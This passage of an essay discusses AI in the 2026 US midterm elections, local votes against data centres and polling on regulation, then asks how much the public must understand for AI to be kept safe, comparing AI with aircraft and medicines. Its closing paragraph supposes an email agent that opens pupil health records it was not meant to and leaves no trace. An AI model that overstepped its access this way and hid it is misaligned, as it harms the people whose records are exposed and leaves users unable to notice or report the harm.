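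Both figures can be right. Someone who voted mainly on prices may also call data centres a major factor, and NBC's question asked about AI and data centres together. The 1% is a better guide to what decided votes, while the 56% better reflects what voters were thinking about.

Campaign spending is weak evidence either way. Gage counts $72.3 million from super PACs focused on AI (super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates). Those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, and those that favour safety rules or oppose the industry spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. But the Democrats won by a landslide, so many of these candidates would probably have lost whatever they thought of AI.

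Voters were clearest about data centres, siding against development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed building them in their own communities. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned against data centres.

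A data centre is easy to vote on because it is nearby and visible, and the choice is yes or no. Blocking one does not make any model safer, though, because an email agent behaves the same way whichever building it runs in. Fewer data centres could slow AI development as a whole, which many voters would welcome. But the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that some of the opposition is to data centres without rules, and voters cannot express that view with a yes or a no.

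Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI was the deciding issue for few voters outside local contests, but that the election result makes strong AI legislation much more likely. If so, legislators may respond to public concern about AI even though it did not get them elected. Safety rules are less risky to pass when a large majority favours them, even if hardly anyone would change their vote over the issue.

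It is unclear whether Congress will act. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) reported in February that many Democratic candidates were making AI regulation central to their campaigns. It also reported that Congress had passed no major AI law and that the Trump administration took a very hands-off approach. Hashim expected the Democrats to hold up to 261 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, short of the two thirds that each chamber needs to override a veto.

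Politicians have also gone against public opinion on AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that President Trump's order against state AI laws defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

### The case of aircraft and medicines

People fly without being able to explain lift, and they take antibiotics without reading the trials. They are reasonably safe because specialists test these products and regulators can keep dangerous ones off the market. If safety in other industries does not depend on public understanding, it may be a mistake to make AI safety depend on it.

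In a Verasight survey, AI came second only to pharmaceuticals in the share of respondents who wanted significant regulation. Medicines are already among the most tightly regulated products, so people may be asking for a kind of regulation they already know and trust, more than complaining that AI lacks rules.

The comparison with aircraft has limits. An aircraft has one main purpose, and everyone can tell when it crashes. A general AI agent does thousands of different jobs, its developer may update it every few months, and many of its failures are invisible to users. An institution that checks AI would therefore need more expertise and faster tests. But public understanding is an even less adequate substitute for such an institution here, because ordinary users are even less able than the institution to find these failures.

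A better reply is that someone first has to demand the institutions. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The public could demand this without understanding chemistry, but it had to know that a medicine had killed people and that nobody had been required to test it. With AI, people may find it harder to trace harm to its cause, and a large enough accident might leave no chance to learn from it.

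Someone also has to monitor the institutions afterwards, because a government can cut a regulator's budget and companies can lobby for tests that are easy to pass. Journalists, consumer groups and independent evaluators do most of this monitoring, so it does not require millions of experts. But they have little power unless enough other people care about the problems they report. Verasight found that politically engaged people were more likely to favour AI regulation, with 71% of primary voters wanting significant regulation, so there is probably an audience for such reports.

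How much the public needs to understand depends on who is supposed to keep AI safe.

| Who keeps AI safe | What most people need to understand | What they can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers, by choosing safer products | That products differ in safety, that a good result does not prove it, and which labels to trust | How testers measure safety |
| Voters, by demanding laws | How a binding check differs from a company's promise, and who would carry it out | The technical standards |
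| Institutions that already exist | How to report harm, and why it matters if someone weakens the institution | Nearly everything else |

This requires people to accept that a system can do harm they cannot see, but not to know that a language model predicts words. People who have only seen good results may find such hidden harm hard to believe.

People may not even be able to report harm. A patient who takes a bad medicine may develop a rash and tell a doctor, but the secretary can't report that her agent opened the health records if it left no sign of doing so. A regulator could solve this by requiring every agent to list the private folders it has opened, in words she can read. She would then need to understand only that "pupil health records" should not be on the list.
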